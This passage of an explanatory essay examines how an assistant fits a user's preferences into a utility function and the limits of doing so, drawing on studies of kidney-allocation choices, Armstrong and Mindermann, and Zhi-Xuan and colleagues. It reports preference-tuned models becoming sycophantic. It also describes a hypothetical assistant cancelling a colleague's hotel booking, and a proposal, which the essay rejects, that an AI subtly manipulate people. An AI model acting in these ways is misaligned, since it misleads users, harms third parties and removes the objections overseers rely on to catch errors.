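| 200 | Yes | 0.89 | 3 |
| 300 | No | 1.00 | 2 |
| 600 | No | 0 | 1 |

If the assistant can write up to 600 words, it chooses the worst reply in the table. A linear program over all increasing functions would make the same mistake and classify the preference for that reply as necessary. The error comes from assuming that longer is always better, which the user's answers so far have not tested.

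Even within the judged range, the option with the highest fitted utility also tends to be overestimated. Suppose the fitted utility of each reply is its true utility plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The best-scoring reply out of 100 has an expected fitted utility of about 3.5, but half of that is error, so its expected true utility is about 1.8. The search still helps the user, but less than the assistant estimates. When extreme errors are more common than extreme true utilities, a larger search can mostly find replies that score highly because of error.

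A hotel at €25 a night looks excellent on price, but it is probably that cheap because of an attribute the assistant hasn't recorded. The simplest precaution is to give no extra credit for attribute levels better than any the user has judged. If an option outside the range the user has judged still looks best, the assistant should show it to the user before booking.

PRISM-X found that language models fine-tuned to suit people's judgements became wordier, more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these traits in conversations that lasted minutes, but never judged what months of such conversations would be like. Kirk and colleagues warn that the traits may do harm over a longer period.

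## Whether the fitted function represents what the user values

A utility function can predict a person's choices and still be a poor guide to what they value. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A function fitted to this person's shopping would accurately predict their next cigarette purchase, but that doesn't show that an assistant should make the purchase for them.

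An assistant that treats the function as an account of the user's values assumes that the user would give much the same answers on another day and that their mistakes follow a known pattern. It also assumes that one scale can measure everything the user cares about and that the function covers every outcome that matters. Critics have disputed all of these assumptions.

### Answers that change from one day to the next

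Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same moral questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each question described two patients who needed the one available kidney, and the participant chose who should get it. In the larger of two studies, the patients could differ in years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. Each session had 60 questions, including six that appeared twice in every session with the patients and features in a new order. The researchers designed three of the six to be easy and three to divide opinion.

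They measured how often a participant departed from their own more frequent choice.

| Study | People analysed | Easy questions | Divisive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 19 | 0.5 to 1% | 5 to 10% |
| Larger | 52 | 0.4 to 1% | 12 to 14% |

The abstract gives a range of about 10 to 18 per cent for controversial questions, but no individual question has an average above 14.2 per cent. In the larger study, two answers from the same person to the same divisive question would agree roughly 80 per cent of the time, similar to the figure given earlier for risky choices. Of the 52 participants, 47 changed their answer to at least one of the six questions.

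Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. Participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and they changed most often when a function fitted to their answers gave the two patients similar priority. The reply to the objection is therefore that answers vary mainly when the options are nearly tied, so choosing the "wrong" one makes little difference by the person's own standards. This is convincing for hotel rooms but less so for kidneys, because someone torn between two patients may regard the choice as very important.

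The fitted functions also changed between sessions. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate function to each session and compared the functions' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, functions from two sessions with the same person made the same prediction for 83 per cent of pairs on average, compared with 78 per cent for functions from different people. But even for simulated participants who followed a fixed rule, predictions from different sessions matched for only 89 per cent of pairs. Much of the difference between sessions may therefore come from fitting a function to so few answers.

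Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question. The researchers grouped participants by the stability of their answers and of the functions fitted to each session. Among the 147 who were more stable on both measures, the functions came to depend on fewer features over time. These people may have been getting tired and concentrating on one or two features, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. An assistant should probably ignore the change if they were tired and follow it if they had worked out what mattered, but their choices are the same in both cases.

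Individually trained neural networks had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were less stable on both measures than for the stable group. This is unsurprising, because random answers are hard to predict. Predictions for the less stable people also generally got worse as more questions passed since training, which is better evidence of real change. The trend was statistically significant for three of the four sessions used for training. A constant rate of random error wouldn't cause this trend, although growing fatigue could.

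Asking an important question again on other days and taking the majority answer, as described earlier, can identify a user's usual choice. It doesn't help when the user is evenly split, because they have no usual choice.

Neither study varied the wording of the questions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites evidence that people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. It also cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Repeating a question wouldn't remove an influence that pushes every answer in the same direction.

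### Mistakes that follow a pattern

*Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2004) assumes that inconsistent choices are random deviations from a true utility function. One of its two algorithms fits a batch of observations, and the other adapts as new observations arrive, which suits changing preferences. Nielsen and Jensen report that both approach the true function even with very few observations. But if a person makes the same mistake every time, an algorithm designed for random errors will treat the mistake as a preference.

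Suppose a booking site shows the room price at the top of the page and the cleaning fee at the bottom. The user's choices fit a function in which a euro of fee counts a fifth as much as a euro of price. That fifth is the product of how much the user minds a euro of fee and the share of the fee they notice. The choices determine this product but not the two factors separately.

| Explanation | Importance of a euro of fee | Share of the fee noticed | Real cost to the user of a €100 room with a €30 fee | Real cost of a €120 room with no fee |
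|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user overlooks most of the fee | 1 | 0.2 | €130 | €120 |
| An employer refunds most of the fee | 0.2 | 1 | €106 | €120 |

The user books the €100 room under both explanations, so further bookings on the same site can't show which is right. But an assistant that notices the whole fee should book the €120 room if the first explanation is right and the €100 room if the second is.

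The assistant could display the total price and see whether the user switches. If the user does, the assistant still has to assume that people choose better when they see the total. That assumption seems reasonable, but the choices alone don't establish it, because someone could in principle mind fees only when they are prominent.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this result. They represent a person's values by a reward function, and call the process that turns those values into behaviour a planner. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person values. Therefore, even knowing how someone would act in every situation is not enough to determine their values.

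Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some of the simplest are absurd, such as that the person values nothing and follows a fixed rule, or that they value exactly what they do and do it perfectly. Reversing both the values and the planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the explanation only slightly longer. The Bradley–Terry formula has the same symmetry. Its probabilities depend only on differences in utility divided by σ, so replacing u with −u and σ with −σ leaves them unchanged. Analysts exclude the reversed solution by requiring σ to be positive, and so assume that people tend to choose what they value more. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this "normative", because they concern what counts as a mistake and observation alone can't justify them.

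A defender can reply that we can start with some assumptions, because people interpret one another's choices every day and often agree about who has made a mistake. Evans and colleagues build some of this understanding into their model. Their simulated people can have false beliefs, choose with some random error and discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward after a delay d is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its immediate value. With k = 1 and d in days, someone would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to them. The same person would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, then change their mind when the thirtieth day arrived.

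In one test, a person goes to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On the trip to the café, they take a longer route that avoids a donut shop. The model assigns a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café and sometimes gives in to temptation. A model that doesn't allow for this kind of inconsistency infers that they prefer donuts.

When Evans and colleagues showed the three trips to 50 people, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. The sample is too small to distinguish that from an even split. Closer agreement between the model and these people would still show only that the model's inferences match those of onlookers. The model also treats the undiscounted utilities as the person's real preferences, which favours what the person wants when planning lunch over what they want when standing outside the donut shop. That is plausible for a smoker who wants to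 quit, but less so for someone who plans austere meals and is glad to abandon them.

An analyst can also look for evidence besides behaviour. According to the Alignment Forum's page, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm suggest that neuroscience could help predict when habit overrides deliberate choice. But an analyst who discounts habitual choices again assumes that deliberate ones better reflect what the person values.

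Asking about decisions with uncertain outcomes can also help show what the user values. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions in which the person has to trade off two kinds of mistake. For example, someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 20 per cent treats getting wet as four times as bad as carrying an umbrella unnecessarily. If the forecasts were always certain, the person's choices wouldn't reveal this ratio.

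The work also gives conditions for identifying the exact trade-off when the person decides suboptimally. Armstrong and Mindermann place no limits on the planner, so any such result must restrict how the person errs. Someone who treated every 20 per cent forecast as 40 per cent would start carrying an umbrella at the same point if getting wet were only 1.5 times as bad.

### Values that no single scale captures

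Even if the user made no mistakes, a single number for each outcome might leave out part of what they value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the view that an AI system should act to satisfy preferences represented by a utility function. It argues that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. If a user wants quiet rooms because they travel with a baby, a fitted weight on quiet records the preference but not the reason, so the assistant can't tell that the weight should change when the user travels alone.

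Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that utility functions neglect values that may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Suppose a user can't rank a job near their parents against a more interesting job abroad, and still can't after the first job's pay rises slightly. No single utility function can represent this, because it would have to give the jobs equal utility before the rise, which would make the first job strictly better afterward.

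A defender can answer by using several functions. Suppose the job near the parents scores 1 for family and 0 for career, and the job abroad scores the reverse. If the user accepts any weight on family from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on career, neither job is better under every weight. A pay rise that lifts the first job's career score to 0.1 gives it a utility between 0.46 and 0.64 as the weight on family increases, while the utility of the job abroad falls from 0.60 to 0.40. The comparison is still undecided, although the first job is better under every weight than it was before the rise.

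The calculation is the same as for necessary preference, but the range of weights means something different. In necessary preference, the range contains every weight compatible with the user's answers. It represents what the analyst doesn't know, so further questions should narrow it. If the user's values are incommensurable, the range is part of the user's preferences, and an assistant that keeps asking until only one weight remains may force the user to invent a trade-off.

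Expected utility theory also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. For example, a user might prefer the assistant to invent a complaint to get a hotel refund. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an assistant with standards appropriate to its role that the people affected negotiate and agree on. A defender of utility models could instead exclude dishonest actions and maximise utility over the rest. That would work, but the rule against dishonesty would come from outside the user's utility function.

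A good assistant still needs to know what the user wants, and a utility function is a convenient way to represent that for many tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning a reward function for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. People are usually willing to trade price against noise when choosing a hotel, but they may not be willing to make such trades when deciding on the care of an elderly parent.

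### Outcomes nobody listed

The additive methods need a fixed set of attributes, but a request such as "sort out my conference trip" allows actions that those attributes don't fully describe. Suppose the best hotel is full and the assistant has access to the company's bookings. It could cancel a colleague's reservation and take the room. This option scores highest on price, quiet and closeness. The function has no attribute for the harm to the colleague, so that harm doesn't lower the score. Testing the function on past bookings wouldn't reveal the problem, because none of them involved taking someone else's room.

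One reply is that the assistant doesn't need a complete list of outcomes. The user can authorise certain kinds of action, such as booking an available room, and require the assistant to ask before doing anything else. The fitted function is then useful for the authorised actions. For other actions, the assistant has to recognise consequences that the attributes don't cover, and fitting the user's comparisons more closely won't help with that.

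Even when the options are fixed, their descriptions can be incomplete. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study of kidney allocation, several participants said they needed more information about the patients to reach a firm judgement, and that this information might change their initial answer.

### Building the function with the user

Researchers in preference disaggregation, the tradition that includes UTA, see the function as something the principal and the analyst build together. The analyst shows the principal what their answers imply, and the principal can revise the answers, reject the function or continue until they accept the result. On this view, the function doesn't have to match one that was already in the principal's mind.

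The kidney interviews give some support to the idea that people construct preferences while answering. While reasoning about a feature, four participants changed their minds about whether it was relevant. Two did so when the interviewer asked why a patient's dependants did or didn't matter. Another began to treat working hours as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant.

Another interpretation is that the interview helped people notice what they had valued all along. If so, their earlier answers are noisy evidence of a fixed preference and may deserve some weight. But if people were forming their preferences as they answered, the earlier answers describe preferences they no longer hold.

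Letting the user inspect the function can resolve ambiguities that their choices alone can't. In the cleaning fee example, the assistant could say, "You seem to count €1 in fees as 20 cents. Is that right?" A user whose employer refunds the fees would say yes, and one who had overlooked them would probably be surprised. This relies on the user's judgement of their own mistakes, which can also be wrong.

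People may also accept the first function they see because it looks authoritative. To guard against this, the assistant can show two functions that fit the answers equally well and the choices each leads to. It could also refit the function using answers to different questions. If the user endorses whichever function they see first, their endorsement is weak evidence of what they value.

### Combining preferences that conflict

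Stuart Armstrong has proposed a more ambitious construction that would combine a person's partial preferences into one utility function for them at a particular time. Partial preferences are the limited comparisons people make when they imagine a situation. They may conflict, and they cover only a small part of the world.

In this procedure, preferences about the world contribute directly to the function, while preferences about one's own preferences (meta-preferences) can change how much the others count. Suppose a user's choices give hotel stars a weight of 0.6 and quiet a weight of 0.4, but the user wishes they cared less about stars. The fitted function ranks hotel A, which has the stars, above hotel B, which is quiet. If the procedure reduces the weight on stars by more than a third, B comes first.

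The resulting function is meant to differ from the user's choices, so the usual tests of fit can't show whether it is right. Armstrong describes it as something to synthesise and aims for an adequate function, even if it isn't elegant. He also wants it to be safe whatever the details of the procedure. In the hotel example, those details decide the booking, because a cut of a quarter leaves A first and a cut of a half puts B first.

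The procedure is also meant to correct for false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person because they expect to be happy and respected, the procedure treats happiness and respect as the preferences. An AI system would then steer them away from that person if the expectation were wrong.

Extending partial preferences to unfamiliar situations is much harder. Someone may value conscious happiness without being able to say which physical systems are conscious, and standard machine learning offers no obvious way to determine which ones are. Armstrong agrees that machine learning can't yet do this.

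He has also suggested that, if the synthesised function were safe enough, it might be desirable for an AI to subtly manipulate people towards it, because they would resist a machine that told them their true preferences. This seems a mistake, because the person's objections may be the only sign that the procedure has gone wrong, and the manipulation would remove them.

### When to act, ask or defer

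These views imply different things about what an assistant should do with a function it has fitted. "Deferring" here means leaving the choice to the user.

| View | Act when | Ask when | Defer when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are random | The function clearly favours one option | Another answer could change a close result | Repeated answers remain evenly split |
| Mistakes are systematic | The same option is best under every plausible account of the mistakes | The user can help to tell those accounts apart | The accounts still disagree after the user's explanation |
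| The assistant's role sets the standard | The task is within its role and the user accepts the trade-offs | The user's reasons or the limits of the role are unclear | The user's values are incommensurable |
| The user helps to build the function | The user has accepted the function for choices of this kind | A new choice conflicts with it | The user hasn't yet formed a preference |
| A procedure combines conflicting preferences | Every reasonable way of combining them favours the same option | The result depends on how much a meta-preference counts | No way of combining them is acceptable to the user |

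The views differ most over the smoker who wants to quit. Suppose an assistant does the weekly shopping for someone who bought cigarettes in 50 of the past 52 weeks but has told it that they want to stop. If the assistant assumes the user's errors are random, it buys the cigarettes. It may leave them out if its model includes temptation, or if it gives enough weight to the wish to quit. An assistant that builds the function with the user would show them the conflict and ask what to do.

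Asking the user once whether to keep buying cigarettes takes a few seconds and lets them set a rule for future weeks. If they say yes, Armstrong's procedure could treat that answer as one more partial preference and still give more weight to the wish to quit. Following the answer seems better for an ordinary shopping assistant, because the user can change the instruction next week and the assistant can't reliably show that the wish to quit represents their values better than the instruction.
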